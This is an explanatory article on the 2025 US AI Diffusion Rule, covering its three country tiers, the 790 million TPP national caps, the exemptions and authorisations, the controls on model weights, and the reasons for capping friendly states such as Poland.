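# The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule: country tiers, chip caps and the objections of capped states

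## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and what came before it?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that limited how much advanced computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. Its official title was "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", where "diffusion" means the spread of AI between countries. Under the rule, 18 close partners of the United States kept almost unrestricted access to advanced AI chips, while countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from buying them. Every other country, including Poland, Israel and India, faced a numerical cap on how much it could buy.

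The US government never enforced the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not require them to. BIS removed the rule from the regulations in November 2026.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a computer program made up of a very long series of mathematical operations, mostly multiplications and additions. The text of the rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), briefly describes how developers make one. They first design the arrangement of the operations and write it as code, but the program produces nothing useful until they train it. In training, they feed in large quantities of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model weights, which are the numbers that decide how heavily each operation counts. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model, which means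 putting in a question and getting an answer.

Training a leading AI model uses a large cluster of connected chips for weeks or months. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of that computation, although a service with millions of users also needs a great many chips. Much the same chips do both jobs, so a data centre that a country builds to serve its banks and hospitals can also train models. The size of the cluster strongly affects how advanced those models can be, and BIS based its rule on that link. It noted that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade and planned clusters many times larger by 2030.

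An ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions quickly, while an AI chip carries out thousands of simple multiplications at once, which suits the arithmetic inside a model. The best-known example when BIS wrote the rule was the H100, which the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Only a handful of companies, most of them American, design chips of this class, and the machines that make the chips come largely from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. A country that wants large AI data centres on its own soil therefore has few alternative suppliers. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the US think tank American Action Forum, notes that Washington and a few allied governments can therefore influence who gets the most important inputs to advanced AI.

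The rule governed where the chips and the weights of the most powerful models were physically located. It placed no new restriction on using American models over the internet, so a capped country could still use AI without owning the chips. A company in Warsaw, for example, could send its questions to a model in the United States.

### Counting computing power

Chips differ too much for a regulator simply to count them, so BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, one takes the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies by the bit length of the operation, that is, by how many binary digits each number in the calculation occupies. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

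1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

With 16-bit numbers, the same chip performs about half as many operations, but each number is twice as long, so multiplying operations by bit length gives almost the same result. The two are multiplied so that a chip gets roughly the same score whatever precision its maker advertises.

The main control applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times that threshold. Because the H100 was so familiar, people often convert the rule's large numbers into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. The cap for one country was 790 million TPP over the years 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100-equivalents, usually rounded to 50,000. The White House made a similar conversion for a smaller allowance in the rule, 26.9 million TPP a year for a single buyer. Officials put it at roughly 1,700 advanced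 chips, or about 15,800 TPP each, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a buyer of newer, more powerful chips reaches the cap with fewer of them. If a chip has twice the TPP of an H100, the cap covers about 25,000 of them.

### How a US export licence works

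The rule's legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress authorised the President to regulate exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, mainly through the Commerce Department. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of Congress, describes how the controls work. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and may require a licence to export them. It can also require one after an item has left the United States, for shipment from one foreign country to another or transfer between parties inside a foreign country.

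A licence is permission for a particular transaction. The exporter applies, names the buyer and the goods, and waits for an answer. For some transactions, BIS offers a licence exception, which lets exporters ship without applying if the shipment meets published conditions. The conditions can include getting a signed promise from the buyer or notifying BIS.

When an export needs a licence, the regulations set out in advance how officials will review the application. Under a presumption of approval, the exporter can expect a licence unless the review turns up a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial comes close to a ban in practice. BIS can also review applications case by case, judging each on its facts. For a company deciding whether to build a data centre, the presumption can matter as much as the licence requirement, because it determines whether approval is routine or uncertain.

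These controls would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, because an Nvidia chip may travel from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Warsaw without entering the country. The foreign direct product rule therefore applies US export regulations to goods made abroad if their makers used certain American software, technology or equipment, as practically every factory able to produce leading AI chips does. Until 2025, the version of this rule for advanced chips applied to particular destinations and companies. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to covered chips bound for anywhere in the world, according to a client note the law firm Covington wrote shortly after the rule was published.

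### The controls of 2022 and 2023

US controls on AI chips began with China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued on 7 October, required a licence to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It also restricted equipment for making such chips and applied new foreign direct product rules to stop factories in third countries from supplying China instead. BIS justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to improve military decision-making and the design of weapons, including nuclear ones, and to run surveillance without regard for human rights.

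In 2023, BIS tried to close ways around the ban it had placed on one destination a year earlier. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), described two kinds of change, the first of which concerned the chips themselves. The 2022 rule had identified restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips. BIS dropped that test and added one for performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area, to prevent designs that stayed just under the threshold.

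The second change concerned diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country that may not have them. BIS required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed state, or with an ultimate parent company there. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the control by buying through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. BIS also added destinations to its list. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *BIS Expands October 2022 Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing*, counted 40 additional countries, chosen because they presented a heightened risk of diversion to China. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, a lawyers' alert from November 2026, also states that exporters needed a licence for about 40 countries under these controls.

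BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, set a presumption of denial for licence applications to export chips to the embargoed countries it covered. For the other countries it covered, including most of the Middle East, the presumption was approval, and licences were required so that officials could see where the chips went. The regulation exempted countries in two groups of trusted partners that the export regulations already recognised. Poland and India belonged to one group and Israel to the other. At the end of 2024, a Polish, Indian or Israeli company could therefore normally buy any number of H100s without a US licence.

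BIS made smaller changes during 2024. In October it opened its "validated end user" programme to data centres, so operators that passed a security review could receive chips without a separate licence for each order. In December it added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

### What was new in January 2025

The earlier controls were based on the judgement that even a small number of advanced chips was dangerous in certain hands, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule was prompted by concern about large numbers of chips going to nearly any foreign buyer. BIS argued that exporting the most advanced models, or the means to produce them, to any foreign country raised the risk of theft or diversion, even if the buyer was reputable and the country was an ally. It cited open-source reporting that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries not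 covered by the controls.

This reasoning led BIS to require a licence for advanced AI chips going to any buyer in any country, with exceptions for the destinations it trusted most. The rule also capped what BIS would license to a friendly state, which the 2022 and 2023 controls had not done. Poland, Israel and India thus went in one step from needing no licence to needing one and facing a cap. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful models for the first time, though it exempted weights that a developer had already published.

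The rule sorted countries into three groups, commonly called Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. Tier 1 held the 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies located and headquartered there could generally keep buying chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Tier 3 held Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, such as China, Russia and Iran. BIS would keep its existing presumption of denial for them. Tier 2 held all other countries. For each of these, BIS would presume approval until licensed chips reached the national allocation of 790 million TPP, and would refuse licences after that. Small orders and vetted data centre operators had separate routes.

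BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which lets an agency put a regulation into force while the public is still commenting on it. It had done the same with its earlier chip rules, in part to prevent buyers from stockpiling before the controls applied, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024). This time the bureau declared the rule effective at once but gave companies 120 days from publication to comply, a period that ended almost four months into the next presidency.

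The new administration used the interval to abandon the rule, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for a year and a half while officials had orders not to apply it. GAO confirmed in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. The 2023 controls also remained in force, though some exporters were unsure of this because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved one of the older requirements into its own worldwide provision. BIS therefore had to state that it was still enforcing that requirement, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS finally removed the AI Diffusion Rule as part of a new regulation on a different problem, Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries' data centres. The new regulation says the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard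 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Timeline

- **7 October 2022:** BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips for China.
- **17 November 2023:** Licence requirements for about 40 countries take effect.
- **13 January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, effective the same day.
- **15 January 2025:** The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, publishes it.
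- **13 May 2025:** The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it.
- **15 May 2025:** The compliance date passes without enforcement.
- **March 2026:** BIS withdraws a draft replacement that it had sent to the White House budget office on 26 February, as Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported.
- **19 November 2026:** Scheduled publication date of the new regulation, which formally removes the rule on publication, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

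## How did the tiers, caps and exemptions work?

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export chips anywhere in the world, but it listed cases in which an exporter could ship without one. The procedure depended on where the chips were going, where the buyer's parent company was headquartered and how much computing power the buyer wanted. A Warsaw hospital ordering 200 H100s, a Polish cloud company ordering 20,000 and an American company building a data centre in Warsaw would each have followed a different procedure.

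The requirement covered chips at or above the main threshold of 4,800 TPP, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density was high enough. Gaming graphics cards mostly stayed outside the caps. BIS widened an existing exception so that exporters needed no licence to send chips anywhere outside Tier 3 if the chips were not designed or marketed for data centres.

### Who was in which tier

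The regulation listed the Tier 1 partners in a supplement, which *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces in plain text. Ten of the 18 partners are members of the European Union. Norway is also on the list, and belongs to NATO but not the EU.

The licence exception for Tier 1 covered a company located there only if the company and its ultimate parent also had their headquarters in Tier 1. Poland was in Tier 2, so a Polish company's subsidiary in Berlin would have needed a licence. The regulation was ambiguous about how officials should review the subsidiary's application. One paragraph set a presumption of approval for any shipment to a Tier 1 country, and the next applied the caps to any company with its headquarters in Tier 2. A German company building in Poland on an ordinary licence also fell under both paragraphs.

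Companies that qualified had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone located or headquartered outside Tier 1 without permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most powerful models. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100-equivalents. The White House fact sheet issued with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described sales to the 18 partners as free of restrictions, which was nearly true of buying the chips but less true of what the owner could do with them afterwards.

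Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries in "Country Group D:5", the US government's list of arms-embargoed states. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a client alert from the US law firm Gibson Dunn, lists China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Venezuela, Cuba, Afghanistan, Iraq and about a dozen others, including Cyprus, an EU member. As under the 2023 controls, the restrictions applied to companies headquartered in these places wherever they operated.

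All other countries were in Tier 2. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, puts the number of capped countries at approximately 120. That looks low, since subtracting the other two tiers and the United States from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves about 150. Tier 2 included Switzerland, Singapore and Yemen. The regulation gave no reasons for individual countries' placements, although BIS explained in general terms what it looked for in a Tier 1 partner.

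### The country allocation

Once a Tier 2 country's licensed chips reached its allocation of 790 million TPP, BIS would review further applications under a "policy of denial". That wording seems to leave less room for exceptions than the "presumption of denial" BIS used for Tier 3, although the law firm Gibson Dunn summarised both as a presumption.

Some reports described this three-year total as an annual quota, and BIS may have caused the mistake. Its preamble to the rule said it would add up the chips licensed to each destination "in a given calendar year". But the regulation itself required officials to count cumulatively from 2025, and described the figure as a ceiling on the installed base that did not renew each year. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also says that a country that used up its allocation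 in 2025 would have to wait until after 2027 for more. BIS set no figure for later years and planned to review the allocations annually with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward the caps. According to the preamble, chips that failed, went missing or left the country would stop counting, which would free some room for replacements. BIS promised to publish a running total for each country on its website.

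The regulation did not set out how to divide the allocation among a country's companies, so a few large early orders could have used it up. Applicants had to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, which could be conditional on the licence, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. The licence lasted one year instead of the usual four. A company could hardly reserve a share for a data centre it had not yet financed, and others might have taken the allocation before a project due to open in 2027 could get a share.

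The cap was the same for Malta as for India. If a government gave the United States assurances about protecting the technology, BIS could raise that country's cap by up to 100 per cent, to 1,580 million TPP or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The White House described these arrangements more broadly, as aligning a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. The list of countries with a higher allocation was blank when BIS published it. A company could also prompt talks by requesting more than the cap in its licence application and naming the officials in its own government whom the United States should contact.

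### Small orders

The low-volume exemption let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, and these chips did not count against the country allocation. The White House expected the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders to fall below this limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. That claim was about the number of orders, though, and a single large data centre can buy more chips than hundreds of universities.

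To use the exemption, the buyer had to sign a statement before the first shipment that it had not already used up its allowance for the year, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP, roughly 200 H100s, required advance notice to BIS. The chips also had to go directly from the exporter to the buyer rather than through a distributor, which was awkward for a university department or small company that normally buys its servers from a local reseller.

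BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. A Tier 1 company that owned chips for someone else to operate could count them against the operator's allowance instead of its own. This allowed an American supplier to provide equipment to many foreign customers while keeping ownership of it.

The rule did not limit the number of buyers in a country. A company that took its full allowance in each of the three years would have 80.7 million TPP, so ten unrelated companies could together hold 807 million, slightly more than the country allocation of 790 million. A country with many medium-sized buyers could therefore go well past its allocation without anyone applying for a licence, but the chips would belong to separate organisations, and none would own a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

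The rule also exempted chips in the supply chain. Private companies outside Tier 3 could receive them to develop, manufacture or store AI hardware bound for customers, if they did not use the chips to train models and kept records of what entered and left each site. Without this exemption, a country that assembles servers for the rest of the world would have used up its allocation on chips passing through.

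### National authorisation

A company that wanted a large data centre in a Tier 2 country could apply to the validated end user programme, which the AI Diffusion Rule divided into a national and a universal version. Under either version, the company could receive chips without separate licences, and those chips did not count against the country's allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, gives the example of a fictional "company ABC". ABC's chips use up the host country's allocation while it buys on ordinary licences, but it gets its own allocation once it has national authorisation.

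Companies headquartered anywhere outside Tier 3 could apply for the national version. It covered one country at a time, so a company building in both Poland and Romania needed two authorisations. The limit applied to each company in each country and rose by stages:

| Period | Maximum installed per company, per country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
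| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These are totals, so a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the following quarter. BIS forecast how large the clusters used to train the most advanced models would become, and set each step of the schedule about 12 months, or one generation, behind that forecast. An authorised operator could therefore build a very large cluster, but about a year later than the leading developers were expected to.

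In 2027 a single authorised company could have had more than six times the allocation of the country it was in, and several companies could hold authorisations in the same country. On paper, national authorisation was by far the most generous route open to a Polish or Indian company, but its value depended on how many companies BIS would approve. Several departments would review each application, and applicants had to provide a list of current and potential customers unless there was a legal obstacle. They also had to show that they could prove the chips were still in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since signals from a chip moved to another continent would take too long.

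BIS did not make clear whether a company's eligibility depended on an agreement between its host government and Washington. In one passage it made such an arrangement a condition, but in another it wrote only that officials might seek assurances first. CSIS understood these assurances to be "strongly encouraged". If they were compulsory, a company could meet every technical requirement and still be ineligible because its host government had not reached an agreement with Washington.

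### Universal authorisation

The universal version was open only to companies that were headquartered in Tier 1 or whose ultimate parent was. One authorisation covered data centres in every country outside Tier 3. BIS would decide a complete application within 30 days where it considered this appropriate. Once authorised, a company had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site.

BIS allowed each of these companies to place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any single Tier 2 country. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A company's total included all the AI computing power that its parents and subsidiaries owned, so the company could not improve its ratios by putting foreign data centres in a separate subsidiary.

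A company that wanted to use its full 25 per cent had to spread it over at least four Tier 2 countries, because 7 per cent in each of three countries comes to only 21. For every chip it placed in Tier 2, it needed three in Tier 1. If it had reached the 7 per cent limit in Poland and wanted one more chip there, it had to add about 13 elsewhere. BIS was using access to foreign markets to influence where companies built the rest of their capacity. Gibson Dunn's lawyers knew of no precedent for such a location requirement in US export regulations.

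The required proportions were close to how the industry's capacity was already distributed. The United States had more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity, and Tier 1 as a whole had more than three-quarters, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by CSIS. The limits would therefore have hurt mainly companies whose plans differed from this distribution. CSIS gives the example of the American cloud company Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have exceeded the 7 per cent limit there.

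### An American cloud company in Poland

Suppose that a US cloud company with universal authorisation owns chips equal to one million H100s. It must keep at least 500,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and may place up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries. Its limit in Poland is 7 per cent:

1,000,000 × 0.07 = 70,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 1,108 million TPP, or 40 per cent more than Poland's country allocation, and none of it counts against the allocation. Three companies of the same size could install 210,000 H100-equivalents in Poland without using any of its allocation of 49,900.

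A Polish cloud company, by contrast, can buy 1,700 H100-equivalents a year under the low-volume exemption. To buy more, it needs licences, and it shares the national cap of 49,900 with every other Polish applicant that has no special authorisation. It can apply for national authorisation and, if BIS agrees, could eventually own more chips in Poland than the American company does. If BIS refuses, or takes a year to decide, the Polish company remains under the national cap.

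The cap mainly restricted computing power owned by companies from the capped countries, and only to a limited extent the total located there. For a Polish business that wanted to rent chips nearby, the difference might have been small. A government that wanted its own companies to own the infrastructure, or did not want to depend on three American suppliers, had more reason to object. Partnership was only a partial solution. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed authorisation, and under the universal version the operator needed its own universal authorisation. A Polish firm could therefore own the building or provide security, but it could not run an American company's chips under that version.

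### The security conditions

Both authorisations came with 19 numbered conditions, some of which concerned the company itself. It needed a record of running large data centres securely, complying with US export law and respecting human rights, or a credible plan for doing so. It could have no ties, including joint research, to military and intelligence organisations on US control lists. It had to follow US restrictions on investment in certain Chinese technology companies, even if it was not American. It also had to tell BIS about joint ventures with companies from Tier 3 countries and about most shareholdings or loans from those countries.

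The supply chain condition was harder to meet. An authorised company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in Tier 3, or on equipment that the US communications regulator had listed as a security risk. CSIS points out that many companies in Tier 2 countries had built Chinese networking equipment into their systems because it was cheaper, so replacing it would have been expensive and technically difficult.

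Other conditions covered the buildings and the staff. A data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for its own cloud suppliers, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS banned windows in the core server areas and required either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The company had to vet people with access to the site and exclude anyone who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service. Former employees of Tier 3 companies needed extra checks.

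An authorised company also had to account for its chips every six months, site by site, including those lost, broken or sold. It needed a plan for shipping chips securely and a procedure for disposing of old ones, and had to open its records and sites to BIS. A company that breached the conditions could lose its authorisation in one country or worldwide. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet the most demanding conditions, those on data centre security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel.

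Large American cloud companies already did much of this for US government customers. CSIS judged that companies from Tier 2 were at a structural disadvantage because they would have to build systems that their Tier 1 competitors already had. Most of the conditions are individually reasonable for a site that holds a model worth billions of dollars, but meeting them to avoid the cap was a heavy burden for a company that intended to run a translation service or analyse medical scans.

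### Model weights and frontier training

Besides limiting chips, the rule introduced a new control on the weights of closed models, meaning models whose weights have not been published. It applied to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. According to CSIS, that was about ten times the computation used to train GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2023 and 2024. BIS saw little point in a lower threshold because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world.

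The regulation included a method for estimating the number. A simple model with *N* weights performs about 2*N* operations to process one item of training data, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4*N* more. With *D* items of data, the total is:

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

For a language model, an item is roughly a word or part of a word. A model with one trillion weights would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion items:

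6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

Developers can also train a model on text that another model has written, and so benefit from computation that the formula leaves out. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single model, BIS required the developer to add the operations spent on generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it.

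The exemption for published weights also covered models made by further training a published model, up to a limit. A closed model was exempt too if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. The effective threshold would have risen as open models improved.

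Where the control on model weights applied, companies headquartered in Tier 1 could receive weights without a licence in Tier 1 countries, and in Tier 2 countries if the facility met the main security conditions. BIS would presume denial for companies headquartered anywhere else. An American developer could run its best model in its own secure data centre in Warsaw, but could not give a copy to a Polish company. The control also covered models trained outside the United States on chips subject to US export law, such as a closed model trained in Paris on Nvidia chips. Gibson Dunn concluded that few closed models would escape the rule, and doubted that BIS could enforce it abroad or that foreign developers would know about it.

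A company with either authorisation needed permission from BIS to train a model above the threshold in a Tier 2 country. It also could not rent out chips, even in the United States, for a company headquartered outside Tier 1 to train such a model. A Polish developer, for example, could not train one in an authorised American company's data centre in Texas.

The regulation placed no such express ban on chips that a Tier 2 company bought under an ordinary licence, although BIS could attach conditions to the licence. The size of the cap alone would not have prevented frontier training. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, 49,900 H100s working together would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months, though one company would first have needed to collect its country's whole allocation in a single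 cluster. The 1,700 H100s that the low-volume exemption allowed in a year would need nearly five years to do the same.

Authorised companies could still fine-tune the most powerful models in Tier 2 countries, which means training a finished model a little further, for example on Polish legal documents. BIS permitted this as long as the additional operations did not exceed 25 per cent of those used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵. Most fine-tuning uses a very small fraction of the original computation, so the limit would have affected few ordinary users. It mainly stopped developers from relabelling much of a training run as fine-tuning.

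The rule placed no new restrictions on renting chips from an authorised company to run a model, or on using a model over the internet. But a business in a capped country could not hold the weights of the best closed models, so it depended on the developer's prices and terms and on continued permission from the US government.

### Fewer chips in each generation

To show how quickly the caps shrank in numbers of chips, CSIS converted the main limits into two newer Nvidia products, the B200 and the GB300, using figures from SemiAnalysis:

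| Limit | H100 | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 22,000 | 13,200 |
| Low-volume exemption, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 742 | 449 |
| National authorisation, 2027 | 320,000 | 140,700 | 84,400 |

CSIS extended the calculation by assuming that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, as the research group Epoch AI had found. At that rate, the country allocation would cover about 6,400 chips of the 2027 generation. CSIS warned that the actual pace could be faster or slower.

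By the TPP measure, 13,200 GB300s have the same computing power as 50,000 H100s, and they take up less space, so a smaller number of chips is not a loss in itself. But a capped country lost ground to Tier 1, where companies could keep buying the new chips without limit. BIS's schedule gives an idea of how much. The ceiling for national authorisation followed the expected growth of the largest training clusters and rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The country allocation stayed at 790 million TPP, when the same growth would have taken it to 6,320 million. In the first quarter of 2025 the allocation for an entire country was larger than the limit for one authorised company, but by 2027 it would have been less than a sixth of that limit.

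### The routes side by side

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Did it use up the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 exception | Companies located and headquartered in Tier 1 | None on quantity; certificate required | No |
| Ordinary licence for Tier 2 | Buyers without another route | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027; up to double with government assurances | Yes |
| Low-volume exemption | Buyers with no Tier 3 parent | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | No |
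| National authorisation | Vetted data centre companies from outside Tier 3 | 633 million TPP per company per country, rising to 5,064 million | No |
| Universal authorisation | Vetted companies headquartered in Tier 1 | 25% of computing power outside Tier 1 and 7% in one Tier 2 country; US companies keep at least half at home | No |
| Manufacturing exception | Private companies developing, making or storing AI hardware outside Tier 3 | None on quantity; no training of AI models | No |
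| Licence for Tier 3 | Buyers located or headquartered in Tier 3 | Presumption of denial | Not applicable |

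## Why cap friendly countries, and how were they sorted?

After the 2023 controls, the Emirati technology company G42 needed a US licence to buy Nvidia chips. Over months of negotiations, it gave up its holdings in Chinese companies, removed equipment made by the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and formed a partnership with Microsoft. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), published on the day BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, reports that US officials considered the deal a success but thought this kind of bargaining was too slow to repeat around the world. They wrote the rule partly to replace such negotiations with standard terms.

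Officials also had to decide how widely to share American chips. Exports earn money for US companies and draw countries away from Chinese technology, and Oracle wanted Washington to "flood the zone". In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the opposite approach, a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI technology within a small club of US allies. The rule was a compromise. Lennart Heim (2025), a researcher at the US think tank RAND, explained it in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* as an attempt to use computing power as leverage over how AI spreads. The United States and its partners would keep their lead and manage the security risks, while other countries would still get useful technology.

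*Silent Saboteurs* (2025), by the US research firm Rhodium Group, infers three aims from the rule's design: to cut China off from advanced chips, to keep the training of the largest models in the United States and trusted countries, and to tie everyone else to American infrastructure and standards before China could offer an alternative. BIS used more diplomatic language, but each aim has some basis in the rule's preamble.

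### Stopping diversion to China

A Chinese buyer could try to get around the 2023 controls by setting up a company in a country those controls did not cover. Even a loyal ally might not notice that a new local firm was buying servers for someone in China. A worldwide licence requirement would at least have shown BIS where the large orders were going.

CSIS interprets the addition of quantity caps as an admission that the United States could not police every data centre. If fewer chips went to places with weak checks, fewer would be available to resell to China.

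The best-known public evidence of diversion in early 2025 was of mixed quality. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, collected several cases in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April. In the two that became famous, smugglers had hidden processors in a false pregnancy bump and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) traced both anecdotes to a 2022 story on a technology news site. According to the headline in Anthropic's footnote, the woman with the false bump was carrying Intel Alder Lake processors, which are made for personal computers.

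Another of Anthropic's examples was an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million or about $226 each, to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. Anthropic elsewhere values 1,700 H100s at roughly $40 million, or about $23,500 each, so few of the 53,000 chips could have been of that class. The operation also began two years before the United States restricted AI chip exports to China.

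A much more relevant case comes from Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers. According to Anthropic, the servers contained Nvidia chips and were meant for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. At $23,500 each, that sum would buy at most 16,600 H100s, about a third of one capped country's allocation. The cap alone would therefore not have stopped a scheme of this size, although a licence application might have exposed it. Ten shell companies could have bought the same number in a year under the low-volume exemption if they hid any common ownership from BIS.

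Chinese companies could also use chips abroad without smuggling them into China. CSIS reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, nearly a fifth of the country's forecast capacity. The chips would stay in Malaysia while engineers in China used them over a network. US officials had worried about such remote access since at least 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

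Specialists soon treated smuggling as an established fact. In April 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised the new administration on how to revise the rule. It recommended better enforcement because illegal shipments were eroding the US lead (CNAS, 2025). Janet Egan, a senior fellow there, repeated that judgement in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), published in July after the administration had dropped the rule. But she also warned that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage other countries to build supply chains without the United States.

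The caps are worthwhile only if a shortage of chips holds China back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the chip embargo his company's main constraint. Anthropic also cited Epoch AI figures showing that, since late 2021, American developers had increased the computing power used to train leading models about fivefold each year, and Chinese developers about threefold. Over three years, that difference would widen the gap by a factor of 4.6. However, the slowdown in China began almost a year before the first chip controls, so the controls cannot be the whole explanation. The figures also concern controls on China itself, and are weak evidence of how much a cap on Portugal would have added.

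### Keeping the largest clusters close to home

BIS wanted to limit even reliable countries partly to prevent diversion and partly because it was concerned about where the clusters that could train the most powerful models would be located. The BIS preamble cites assessments by US intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced models could help people without expert knowledge build weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS expected these dangers to be greatest in the newest models, whose abilities nobody would yet have studied properly.

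It therefore wanted the technology to spread in stages. If the largest clusters and the best closed models reached most countries about a generation late, governments and developers would have time to examine each generation and work on safeguards. This is probably the best argument for capping a trustworthy country, because it holds even if nobody there would pass a chip to China. It is also the reason for the one-year lag in the limits for national authorisation.

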